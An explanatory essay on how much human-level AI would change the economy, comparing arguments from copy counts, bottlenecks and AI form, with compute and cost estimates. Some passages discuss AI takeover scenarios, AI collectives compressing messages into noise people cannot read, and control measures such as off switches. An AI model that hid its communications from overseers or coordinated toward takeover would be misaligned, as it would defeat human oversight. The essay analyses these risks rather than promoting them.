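Some readers object that nobody could manage Karnofsky's several hundred million copies within a year, or find useful work for them. An engineering firm with 300 employees that received 30,000 copies of an excellent engineer would have to decide what each copy should work on, give it the right files and make sure no two redesigned the same bridge. If one person can supervise ten copies, 300 million copies would need 30 million supervisors.

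Some work would be much easier to divide among copies. An archive could give each copy a different box of letters to translate, with little need for coordination. Firms would also have had years of practice with less capable systems. But the best reply is probably that supervision is largely remote work, so copies could do most of it. A firm might spend six months getting one department of twenty copies to run well, then duplicate the whole department, including its manager. People would still have to decide what the departments should do and whether to trust them.

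Even a well-managed department needs customers, and here Narayanan's own examples partly support Karnofsky. About ten years ago the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would almost disappear within five years, but according to Narayanan their number has grown, partly because faster and cheaper work attracts more demand. He says that employment of translators has also held roughly steady, and that there is no limit to how much people could translate. Narayanan uses these examples to argue that people keep their jobs, but if demand grows this easily when work gets cheaper, there may also be plenty for the copies to do. The employment figures may also overstate how well freelance translators are doing, given the decline in small jobs on Upwork.

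However, AI could be kept busy without being useful. For example, it makes it easier to file a lawsuit, which creates work for the lawyers on the other side. Narayanan and Kapoor describe such cases as arms races, in which everyone does more and society gains little. A country could employ a million copies of an AI lawyer in this way without making anyone better off. A tenfold increase in court cases would still be a large social impact, though an unwelcome one.

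Work that benefits people often includes steps that can't be done on a computer. AI copies that design a thousand new drugs would still need patients for the trials, and Narayanan says trials often take 10 to 15 years. Bottlenecks therefore seem to be a strong objection to the claim that several hundred million copies would be fully productive within a year. The objection is much weaker over a decade, because firms would learn how to use the copies and could expand the work that best suits the copies.

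### Workers who fit an existing job

Defenders of the argument from numbers can reply that human-level AI should need less reorganisation than electricity did. Many companies already employ accountants nobody in the office has met. To hire one, a company sends a contract, opens an email account and shares some files. If an AI system could do everything such an accountant does, the company could bring it in the same way and would not have to change much else. People in the AI industry call such a system a "drop-in replacement".

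Narayanan and Kapoor are extremely sceptical that such workers would let a firm skip careful testing and integration. Narayanan recalls that factory owners had also hoped for a drop-in replacement for the steam engine. His main evidence about AI concerns reliability. A system that gets 70% of tasks right might always succeed on the same 70%, so a firm can safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time, so somebody has to check everything. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

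This is a good reason to keep the accountant for now, but it does not show what would happen once a system met the standard. An AI that made serious mistakes on unpredictable days would not meet it, just as an accountant who did so would not count as skilled. The comparison with the steam engine is harder to answer, because it suggests that a firm gains only part of the benefit if it replaces one thing with another and changes nothing else.

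A firm that replaces its accountants one for one with AI puts them out of work immediately, even if its own gain is small, whereas a factory owner who replaced a steam engine did not have to dismiss anyone. Job losses could therefore come well before any large increase in output. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move to tasks that nobody has automated yet. This has usually worked in the past, but human-level AI could by definition do most of the remote work that people might move to. Displaced workers would have to look for physical jobs, or for jobs in which customers insist on a person or the law requires one.

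### What would count as evidence against each view

It is hard to say what would prove Narayanan and Kapoor wrong. They describe their thesis as almost tautological, and say that neither a disappointing new model nor an impressive one should change anybody's mind about it. But they have made some claims that events could contradict, including those about forecasting and persuasion. They also said in 2025 that the world would look pretty much the same in 2027. They plan to turn their leaderboard for AI agents into a warning system that detects when agents become capable enough to transform a field, and say that this would put their views under much more strain.

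They also accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves without human help. Narayanan still doubts that such a laboratory breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work. The speed of the last stage, adaptation, would be a plainer test. If hospitals or law firms reorganised themselves around AI within five years of getting reliable products, the prediction that adaptation takes decades would be wrong for those fields, whether or not any system had improved itself.

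The argument from numbers applies only once systems are good enough, so its defenders can always say that slow progress today doesn't count against it. The argument would be weaker if systems met the remote-work standard and cost little to run, but sat idle for years because their owners could find nothing useful for them to do. New companies might provide earlier evidence, since they have no old routines to reorganise. If companies that rely on AI from the start grow no faster than established ones, even with cheap and reliable systems, the obstacles probably lie with customers, regulators and physical work, and more copies would not remove them.

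## The case that impact depends on what form the AI takes

People who argue from numbers and people who argue from bottlenecks both compare human-level AI to a new kind of worker. People who hold the third position think this comparison leaves out too much, because "human-level" describes only the work a system can do, not how people can check that work or whether the system has aims of its own.

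A shipping company might want AI to plan its routes, fill in its customs forms and answer its customers. It could buy one system that does everything, a team of identical systems that divide the work, a separate program for each task, or a model that plans routes better than any person but often misreads customs forms. Each of these might save the company the same amount in the first year, but the company would have to expand and supervise them in quite different ways.

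### One agent or many

A developer who trains a single agent adjusts the whole system in response to the same feedback, so its parts learn to fit together. In the AXRP podcast interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo gives this as a reason to expect one system to be more efficient than several that try to co-operate. But if the shipping company's trade doubles, it has to run a second copy of the whole agent, including skills it does not need more of. Supervision is simple in one respect, since there is only one system to test or switch off. However, the parts may have developed ways of exchanging information that people can't read, and if the developer trained the system towards the wrong goal, the mistake affects all its work at once.

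A single agent might soon become many, because a trained model is so easy to copy. Ngo (2020), in *AGIs as collectives*, uses the term collective AGI for a group of many AIs that work together much as people do. Each member is generally intelligent by itself and can take on any role. Ngo points out that millions of people together took over the world from the chimpanzees by building on what others had learned, and that no individual human was clever enough to do it alone.

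Ngo then compares a collective with a single AGI that can do the same amount of research or planning. The members of a collective need a common language, which people might be able to read, especially if they limit how much data the members can send. One reader of the essay objected that the members would then compress their messages into what looked like random noise to anyone else. A collective can also reorganise itself, unlike a single AGI, whose parts fit together rigidly. Ngo thinks a human with a brain twice the normal size would be much more intelligent than two people working together, but it is far easier to improve how two people work together than to improve a brain.

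It is harder to tell whether a collective or a single agent would have more dangerous goals. A collective's members may want different things, so Ngo expects it to pursue any one goal less strongly than a single agent would. But competition among the members could push the whole group towards dangerous behaviour, just as competition between companies makes humans more dangerous to chimpanzees. The group might also be difficult to retrain. If forty copies do badly as a team, the developer may not know which one to correct. And when one copy starts to learn a new skill, it may disrupt the others' work, which lowers the reward and teaches the copy to stop trying to learn it.

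In 2020 Ngo thought it unclear which form people should prefer. By the time of the AXRP interview, he did not expect having many systems to add much safety. Copies of the first system will be as reliable as the original at doing what people intend. This supports part of Karnofsky's scenario, since copies of one model would presumably share any hostile goal, even if they were poor at working together.

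The line between one agent and many may not be sharp. A reader of Ngo's essay proposed a thought experiment in which someone cuts every cable between two halves of the computers. If each half keeps pursuing a goal on its own, there were at least two agents. Many real systems would probably give a mixed result, such as one half that could still make plans but not carry them out.

### General ability without a general agent

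In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argues that separate programs for separate tasks could together have general ability. Drexler calls this model comprehensive AI services. Some services do jobs such as translation or engineering design, others co-ordinate them, and others develop new services on request. A collection that can develop any service people need is generally intelligent, even if no single program in it is.

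Drexler gives the example of translation. A program might need to know a lot of history, psychology and chemistry to translate well, but its task is bounded, because it ends once the program has translated the text it was given. Drexler sees no reason why such a program should have long-term plans or try to preserve itself, however much it knows.

Each service can be copied separately. The shipping company could run 500 copies of the customs service and only one of the route planner, whereas every copy of a general agent would include a route planner. What the customs service learns in one office can also improve it in all the others. Drexler compares this to self-driving cars, whose developers can collect experience from millions of miles of driving a day and use it to improve every car. Sotala's advantages mostly required minds that somebody can modify, and in this scheme developers modify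 the services whenever they release a new version.

Drexler expects people to supervise AI services closely, because finding out what customers want is part of making a useful product, though basic research on AI could run fast with much less guidance. He also expects people to keep control of strategy. Competition may force an army to let AI react to an incoming missile, but a government choosing a long-term policy has time to read the AI's advice and reject it.

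A weakness of dividing AI into separate services is that some work may belong to none of them. Suppose a port closes and the route planner sends the ships elsewhere, but the customs service keeps filling in forms for the old port. An employee who handled both jobs would notice the mistake, and so would a general agent. Companies might therefore prefer general agents even if services were safer. Current practice mixes the two, since AI companies train general models that many of their customers use for narrow tasks.

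AI could still have a large impact under Drexler's model. He argues that AI will gradually automate all human tasks, including AI research, and will therefore speed up its own development. He also warns that criminals could misuse the services and that other people could use them to build dangerous agents. If he is right, though, nobody has to fear that the services themselves will become a hostile population like Karnofsky's. A customs service has no lasting purpose that it could share with a million others, and Drexler thinks people could easily disrupt collusion among AI systems.

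### Skills that do not match a person's

Any of these systems might also be much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others. Running such a model at fifty times human speed is therefore not like giving a person fifty times as long to think. At the shipping company, it might read a day's contracts in ten minutes, then fail to read a smudged stamp that a trainee could read. Running it faster or running more copies would not help, because every copy would fail on the same stamp.

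Uneven skills also make a system harder to supervise. A manager who sees an employee draft an excellent contract can assume the employee can also count its pages. With an AI system, the manager has to test both skills, and may not think to test the second until something goes wrong.

Ngo hopes that uneven skills might make AI less dangerous for a while. In the AXRP interview he says that humans evolved to be good at taking over new areas, gathering resources and fighting, and are not particularly specialised in mathematics or economics. AI systems might therefore surpass people at useful research before they surpass them at gaining power, but he expects them to be better at both eventually.

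A system can do roughly everything a skilled remote worker does only when its weakest relevant skill is good enough. By then its strongest skills will probably be far beyond any person's, so its impact should be larger than that of a worker with ordinary human abilities. Uneven skills therefore don't reduce the impact of a system that meets this standard, as an objection to the lower bound would require. But they make "human-level" a poor guide to when the effects begin, because the strong skills may affect society years before the weak ones catch up.

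### Two time horizons for one model

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures how their success rate falls as tasks get longer. It pays skilled people to do a set of software tasks, records how long they take, and then runs an AI agent on the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured in human working time, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it is expected to succeed 80% of the time.

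In May 2026 METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning it could complete about half of the tasks that take a person that long. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives its 80% horizon as only 3 hours and 6 minutes. The model could therefore handle tasks that take a person two working days or less than half of one, depending on how often its user could tolerate failure.

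METR fits a curve to the results that gives the chance of success as 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours for Mythos Preview, its 80% horizon implies that b is about 0.84. METR (2026) points out that some tasks are worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time. On this curve, Mythos Preview would be that reliable only on tasks of up to about ten minutes.

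The ten-minute figure is only an illustration, because METR does not think its data can support estimates at very high reliability. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of lengths. The curve also has only two parameters, so the 80% figure is not fully independent of the 50% one. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and estimates below 16 hours also have large errors. It estimated the 50% horizon of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20 hours. Whatever the exact figures, an employer who needs fewer failures has to give the model shorter tasks.

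The differences between kinds of work are larger still. In January 2026 METR reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen than for software and research, partly because the models were poor at interpreting images. The software tasks are also more self-contained than most jobs, and a program can score the results. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole.

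More copies can make up for some failures. If a program can check the result, the owner can have five copies attempt a task and keep any answer that passes. If each copy had a 50% chance of success and failures were independent, at least one of the five would succeed 97% of the time. But the failures are not independent. According to METR, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks close to its horizon, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. With that pattern, even a thousand copies would complete only about two-thirds of the tasks. This also partly answers Narayanan's question about whether a system fails on the same tasks every time, since GPT-5 failed consistently on some tasks and unpredictably on others.

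Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time on software tasks that would take people years or even decades, provided the tasks are easy to check and need few new ideas. At a 90% success rate, it predicts that AI will manage only tasks that would take people hours or days. If that is right, two people with good evidence could differ a hundredfold in their estimates of the same model's capability because they use different success rates.

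### Engineers who cannot do research

Most jobs combine tasks that are easy to check with tasks that are not. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a job of this kind. The agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

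The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand expected them to get stuck on errors they could not fix. But the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents began with sensible ideas, much like the ones the human authors had first tried, and dropped them after small tests on poor data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats to their claims instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

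A thousand copies might have done better if a program could have picked out the best of their thousand papers. The agents had their own AI reviewer, which accepted none of their drafts. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that because both papers were bad, nobody can tell whether the reviewer could detect poor quality or would have rejected any paper.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written what they were reading. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team, which includes Narayanan and Kapoor, are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which found more realistic data but failed in much the same ways and used up its $3,000 in just over two days. Companies have released stronger models since, so these gaps may already be smaller. The experiment still illustrates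 how misleading a single level of ability can be, because a laboratory that needed engineers could have used these agents at once, while one short of good ideas would have gained very little.

### Many routes to a large effect

People who expect a large impact can reply that they don't need to know the form. A collective might take over remote work because it has so many members, a system of services might speed up research, and an uneven model might transform one field, such as computer security, while remaining very bad at others. This argument is disjunctive, meaning that any one of its several routes to the conclusion would be enough.

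Ngo suggested that an AGI would be safer if it pursued goals less strongly. Wei Dai, who has written a great deal about AI risk, replied in the comments on Ngo's essay that there are many separate arguments for AI risk, any one of which could be enough, and that most types of AGI are probably unsafe, so removing one dangerous property would not help much. He had a list of about thirty scenarios and arguments.

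Ngo thought most of Dai's arguments deserved little weight so far. He said that almost all arguments about the future are bad, and that people should start to take one seriously only after somebody has examined its assumptions and looked for ways it could fail. Most of Dai's had not received even one critical blog post. Ngo suspected that their credibility came from two better-known arguments, one about an intelligence explosion and one about AI systems that seek influence. He asked whether Dai's arguments would still be convincing if both of those were wrong, and added that arguments that share premises are not highly disjunctive.

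Dai answered that he had written many of them for that case, and Ngo withdrew the question. But they still disagreed about the burden of proof. Ngo thought it fell on anyone who predicts an unprecedented disaster. Dai thought that civilisation's ability to harm itself had always grown with its power, and that it was hardly bold to predict this would continue. He compared Ngo to someone before the nuclear age who worried only about bombs that might ignite the atmosphere, because nobody had worked out the other dangers in detail.

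Ngo read three of Dai's posts at Dai's request. He found their concepts too abstract to rely on and compared them to a warning someone might have given a thousand years ago, that the corruption of honour threatened humanity's survival. He had more sympathy for Dai's concern that AI could corrupt human values, since it resembles the familiar problem of manipulation, but he thought it needed far more work. Ngo seems right that a route nobody has examined should get a low probability. Dai's conclusion could still hold, because many unlikely routes can add up to a likely outcome, depending on what they have in common.

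Suppose three routes to a large impact each have a 20% chance of success (the numbers are invented). If the routes are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.8³, or 51%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 49%. Now suppose that all three require AI to be cheap to run, which has a probability of 50%, and that if it is, each route has an independent 40% chance. Each route still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.6³), or 39%.

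The gap widens as the list gets longer. Thirty independent routes at 20% each would make a large impact almost certain, but if all thirty need cheap AI, the chance of a large impact can't exceed 50%. The same numbers show why Ngo's question was a good one. If two of three independent routes fail, the last still has a 20% chance. If the routes share a premise, the last one's chance falls to about 11%, because two failures are evidence that the premise is false.

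If only one form of AI comes to dominate, the overall chance of a large impact is an average over the forms, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose all four are equally likely, and the chance of a large impact is 80% with a single agent or a collective, 70% with services and 30% with an uneven model that never fills its gaps. The overall chance is then 65%, lower than for three of the four forms. A defender of the disjunctive argument therefore has to show that most forms would have a large impact, not just list more of them.

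### What survives a change of form

Some conclusions hold for all four forms. If AI can do what a skilled remote worker does and costs less, employers can buy much more remote work than before. A translator whose clients leave for a translation service is no better off than one whose clients leave for a general agent. People can also deliberately misuse any of the four. Because all four are software, a developer who improves one copy of a system can usually improve its other copies.

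Conclusions about takeover depend much more on the AI's form. Karnofsky's scenario requires agents that share lasting goals, so it fits a collective of copies quite well and a system of bounded services badly. Methods of control also depend on the form. An off switch is more useful against one large agent than against a system whose parts run in many companies. Limiting how much data AIs can send each other might help people follow what a collective is doing, but it would reveal little about what happens inside a single agent.

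The number of copies also depends on the form. Without knowing the form, a labour ministry could still prepare for cheaper remote work if it assumed the AI would have a low cost. But it could not tell which occupations to help first, because that depends on which skills the systems acquire early and how reliably they perform them.

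## How many copies could run, and how fast

A labour ministry that assumed low costs would still want to know how many AI workers to expect. This is easier to estimate than most things about future AI, because a company that has just trained a large model must have many chips, and it can run the model on those chips once training ends. The size of the training job therefore gives some idea of how many copies the company could run immediately, without buying more hardware.

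### From training to running

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words (about four tokens for every three English words). To learn from a token in training, a model first processes it as it would in use. A second calculation, about twice as large, then determines how to adjust the weights. Training on one token therefore takes about as much computation as processing three tokens in use. A company that has trained a model on a trillion tokens has enough chips to process about three trillion tokens in the same length of time.

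A model ten times as large takes ten times as much compute to train on the same text, but also ten times as much to run, so its size doesn't affect how many copies could run on the compute used to train it. That number depends on how much data the model trained on and how many tokens it uses to do an hour's work.

In a 2023 forecast, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt calculated how many tokens GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, could process with the computation used to train it. Training took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and processing one token takes 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so the same amount of computation would process about 9 × 10¹¹ tokens. Steinhardt assumed that people think at 380 words, or about 500 tokens, a minute. At that rate, a person would need 1.8 billion minutes, or about 3,400 years, to think through that many tokens.

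Those 3,400 years are GPT-3's training-to-running ratio, the number of years of human-speed work that the computing power used to train it could run afterwards. (GPT-3 could not do a person's job, so "work" here just means a quantity of text.) Dividing the ratio by the length of the training run in years gives the number of copies the same chips could run at once. If training took a year, the chips could run 3,400 copies at human speed. If it took three months, the company must have had four times as many chips and could run 13,600 copies.

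This is a lower bound because the company can get more chips. Steinhardt estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 0.01% of the world's computing power, which left plenty to buy or rent. He expected later training runs to use a larger share and leave less room to expand, but he still thought a determined company might run ten times as many copies as its training chips allowed.

The bound also assumes that the company still has the chips, which it may not if it rented them, and that it is willing to use them for nothing else. It assumes, too, that the chips work as efficiently when running the model as they did in training. They are often less efficient, because a chip that generates one token after another spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) assumes that chips running OpenAI's models achieve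 only 5% to 30% of their theoretical maximum. If a cluster achieved 40% in training and 10% in use, it would run a quarter as many copies as the simple division gives.

### Three hundred million years or two million

In a footnote to Cold Takes, Karnofsky divides his figure of 10³⁰ FLOP for training by the 10¹⁴ FLOP per second needed to run one copy. The result is 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years of work.

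These are years of continuous work, without sleep or weekends. An employee who works 2,000 hours a year works less than a quarter of the year's 8,760 hours, so people would need about 1.4 billion working years to match the total.

Karnofsky chose both inputs to fit an early arrival, around 2036. His running cost is a tenth of the central estimate in Cotra's report, and his training budget is about ten times what the report expects to be available by then. He says the report's central assumptions would give an even higher figure, presumably because they make training so much more expensive.

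Steinhardt's forecast for 2030 starts from GPT-3's 3,400 years. He expected the largest training runs of 2030 to use about 10²⁸ FLOP, 33,000 times as much as GPT-3. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a rule for training the best model with a given amount of compute, model size and the amount of data each grow by the square root of the increase in compute. The figure in years therefore grows by the square root of 33,000, or about 180. GPT-3 was also about four times too large for the compute used to train it, so a well-proportioned model would have had a figure four times as high. Multiplying 3,400 by 180 and by 4 gives roughly 2.5 million years.

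Steinhardt then allowed for a shortage of good text. In a pessimistic case, developers would find only eight times as much data, and the ratio would rise eightfold instead of 180-fold. If they used extra computing power to generate training data with the models themselves, the ratio might rise 300-fold. He guessed about 100-fold and settled on 1.8 million years, with what he thought was an even chance that the answer lay between 0.4 and 10 million. His rounded factors multiply to 1.4 million, a small difference compared with the width of that range.

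Karnofsky's figure is about 175 times Steinhardt's, almost entirely because the training budget in Karnofsky's example is a hundred times larger. Steinhardt's figures also imply that running a copy takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which is less than twice what Karnofsky assumes.

Karnofsky's and Steinhardt's estimates would still differ somewhat if they assumed the same training budget. Karnofsky assumes a fixed level of ability, so a copy takes the same amount of compute to run however much the developer uses for training. Steinhardt assumes that a company trains the best model it can with its budget, so a bigger budget produces a larger model that takes more compute to run. For this reason, he thought Karnofsky's estimate a bit high and would expect about 18 million years of work with a budget of 10³⁰ FLOP.

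A training budget of 10³⁰ FLOP is also far out of reach today. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, the world's AI chips are equivalent to around 20 million Nvidia H100s. An H100 can do very roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so the training run would take about 19 months even if all of these chips worked on it at full speed and did nothing else. If human-level AI arrives soon, it will come from a much smaller training run, and its owner will start with far fewer copies than Karnofsky describes.

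### If a copy needs as much computing power as a brain

Nobody can measure the running cost of a human-level system that doesn't exist yet, and one substitute is to estimate the computing power of the human brain. Grace (2016), in *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?*, reports estimates from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ FLOP per second, with a median of 10¹⁸. The number of years of work changes in exact proportion:

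| FLOP per second for one copy | Source of the figure | Work from 10³⁰ FLOP of training | Work from 10²⁸ FLOP of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹³ | Lowest brain estimate in Grace | 1 billion years | 10 million years |
| 10¹⁴ | Cold Takes | 300 million years | 3 million years |
| 10¹⁵ | Central estimate in Cotra's report | 30 million years | 300,000 years |
| 10¹⁸ | Median brain estimate in Grace | 30,000 years | 300 years |
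| 10²⁵ | Highest brain estimate in Grace | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

On the median brain estimate, the owner of Karnofsky's system could run about as many copies as a large company has employees. Grace similarly concluded that turning all the world's computers in 2016 into minds as efficient as the median brain would have added between a hundred and a thousand minds, about as many as a project could hire for a few hundred million dollars a year. Today's AI chips could run about 20,000 such minds at full speed, or 200 million if each needed only as much computing power as a copy of Karnofsky's system.

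The high estimates matter most for brain emulations. A trained model only has to produce the accounts or the contract, and there is no particular reason to expect this to take as many calculations as a brain performs. Existing models are some evidence that it takes fewer. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. At 500 tokens a minute, it would use about 10¹² to 5 × 10¹² FLOP per second, at most a twentieth of what Karnofsky assumes. But this comparison treats a GPT-5 token as worth as much as a token of human thought, which is doubtful.

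### Faster copies or more of them

Steinhardt and a colleague timed OpenAI's models in April 2023. GPT-4 produced about 370 words a minute, close to the assumed speed of human thought, and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo produced about 1,200. For 2030, Steinhardt forecast a speed five times that of a person, with a range of 0.5 to 20 times. Larger models tend to be slower because their layers of calculation have to run one after another. Better chips and software make models faster, and companies have a commercial reason to make a model write faster than its users can read. Steinhardt thought that speed beyond about five times a person's would be less useful in practice. He was still very uncertain after spending more than ten hours with the data on model sizes and chips.

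Running copies faster on a fixed number of chips means running fewer of them, so speed alone doesn't get more work done. Suppose a cluster took 1.2 years to train a model with a ratio of 1.8 million years. It could then run 1.5 million copies at human speed or 300,000 at five times human speed. Either way, it would take 1.2 years to do 1.8 million years of work. Steinhardt says his 2030 system could do that work in 2.4 months. This is possible only if the owner has enough chips to complete the whole training run in 2.4 months, six times as many as in the example.

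Engineers can also make a copy run faster than is efficient by splitting each step of the calculation among more chips. Each step finishes sooner, but the chips waste some of their capacity passing results to one another. Steinhardt estimates that k³ copies could be replaced by one copy running k² times faster, with total output falling by a factor of k. If k is 5, one copy at 125 times human speed would replace 125 copies at five times human speed, and total output would fall from 625 hours of human work per hour to 125.

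Steinhardt concludes that the owner could exchange 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months for 360,000 years of work in three days. His own rule doesn't support this. The original output takes 1.8 million copies running at five times human speed, and the rule divides that number by 125, leaving 14,400 faster copies. Each does a year's work in three days, for a total of 14,400 years. To produce 360,000 years of work, they would need the full 2.4 months. Doing it in three days would take 25 times as many chips. He seems to have divided the number of copies by 5, which is the factor for total output.

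The corrected figure is still impressive, and some owners would accept lower output to get that speed. A bank whose computers were under attack would probably prefer one defender who could do a day's work in twelve minutes to 125 who each needed nearly five hours, provided the work didn't have to wait for anything else.

### An hour's work in tokens

Words per minute were a reasonable measure of speed when models answered immediately, but current models use many tokens to reason before they answer. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on METR software tasks that take a person an hour. A person who thinks at 500 tokens a minute would use 30,000 in that time, so GPT-5 uses about 3 to 33 times as many.

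To finish such a task in an hour, a model has to produce between 28 and 280 tokens a second. GPT-4 produced about 12 a second in the spring of 2023. A model that produced 50 a second would run at six times the speed of human thought by Steinhardt's measure, but would take between half an hour and five and a half hours to finish the hour-long task. It might be much faster at other work. Epoch AI gives the example of translation, where GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person would use in thinking about the same text.

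Forecasts of very fast AI depend on how much the AI has to think. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, reports an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI systems work at 10 to 100 times human speed. Ord comments that systems which reach human-level ability by thinking for longer might be slower than people.

### How many workers could today's chips run?

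Epoch AI tried to count the "digital workers" that OpenAI could already deploy on tasks its models can do. It estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100 chips for running models, enough for about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, that is roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. As a check, it estimated that ChatGPT sends about 4 billion messages a day of about 4,000 tokens each, which comes to 20 trillion tokens with some allowance for other uses. Its final estimate, which combined both methods, was 19 trillion tokens a day.

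The number of workers then depends on how many tokens a day's work takes. At the speed of human thought, an eight-hour day takes 240,000 tokens, so 19 trillion tokens equal the work of about 80 million people. If each hour of work takes as many tokens as GPT-5 uses on METR's tasks, the same 19 trillion equal the work of only 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI combines these estimates into a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

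Dividing the same computing power by 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a common estimate for the brain, gives only about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI calls this about 500 times smaller than its own estimate, although 7 million is only 70 times 100,000. Part of that 70-fold gap exists because the 100,000 would work round the clock and the 7 million eight hours a day. Existing models thus seem to need less computing power than the brain comparison suggests, at least on tasks they can do.

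Milkweed's *Compute as People* makes a rougher calculation and gets a fairly close result. It estimates from the prices of models and chips that half an hour on one H100 replaces an hour of expert work, again only on tasks that current models can do. An H100 would do two hours of human work per hour, compared with about five on Epoch AI's median. Applied to all 20 million H100-equivalents in the world, Milkweed's figure gives about 120 million full-time workers and Epoch AI's about 290 million. Milkweed puts the number of human knowledge workers at roughly a billion. So if today's models could suddenly do everything a skilled remote worker does, using the same number of tokens, all the AI chips on Earth could do between an eighth and a third of the world's knowledge work. That would be an enormous change, but a good deal smaller than one company running as many AI workers as there are people.

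These are all estimates of capacity. Figures for actual use are scarce, but Anthropic has published one about itself. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on the company's most-used internal platform. They made more than a billion decisions that month, or about one every 80 seconds per agent. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

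Thirty thousand agents is around a hundredth of what Anthropic could presumably run, if Amodei is right that the chips used to train a frontier model can run "millions" of copies. The comparison isn't exact, because an agent may use several copies of a model or spend much of its time waiting for a program to finish. The figure also leaves out Anthropic's customers, who probably use far more of its chips than its own engineers do. It does show that a company can find work for tens of thousands of agents at once, but not that the work produces results.

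A company might also run fewer copies than it could because AI research needs chips for experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that if an AI researcher's ideas are no better than those of the best human researchers, the company should run no copies and use the chips to test the ideas it already has. This seems too strong, since agents can also write the code for the experiments, but there is clearly a trade-off. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a well-known scenario of rapid progress, a leading company gives 35% of its computing power to experiments. By the end of 2027, the company runs about a million copies at 50 times human speed on just 6% of its computing power. These copies are more intelligent than any person, and the forecast assumes large gains in efficiency before then.

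### Do running costs rise or fall?

Ord thinks the first human-level systems may be few and expensive. Developers used to improve models mainly by spending more on training. They now also get better results by running a model for longer on each task, which makes every task more expensive. Suppose a human-level model needs a hundred times as much computing power per task as an equally able model that relied on training alone. The same chips would then run a hundredth as many copies, and Amodei's millions of copies would become tens of thousands. For a while, the AI might cost more than the people it could replace.

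Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, estimates the hourly cost of AI agents by dividing the cost of a task by the time it would take a person. The data come from a METR chart that plots the length of task an agent can do against the money it spends. At each model's most economical task length, the agents cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. They cost far more near the limits of their ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could complete half the time.

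Ord warns against relying too heavily on these figures. METR was still estimating the prices of OpenAI's models when it made the chart, and he suspects the true costs were several times lower. Epoch AI multiplied the number of tokens by the price and got a lower figure for GPT-5, $1 to $10 for an hour-long task. The chart also covers only a few models, and Ord describes the correlation between longer tasks and higher hourly costs as weak but clear.

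Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, accepts that new abilities can be expensive at first but expects the price to fall quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 did as well with about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, equivalent to fivefold in a year. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching any given level of ability generally falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. At the fast end of that range, a task that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it might cost $500 two years later.

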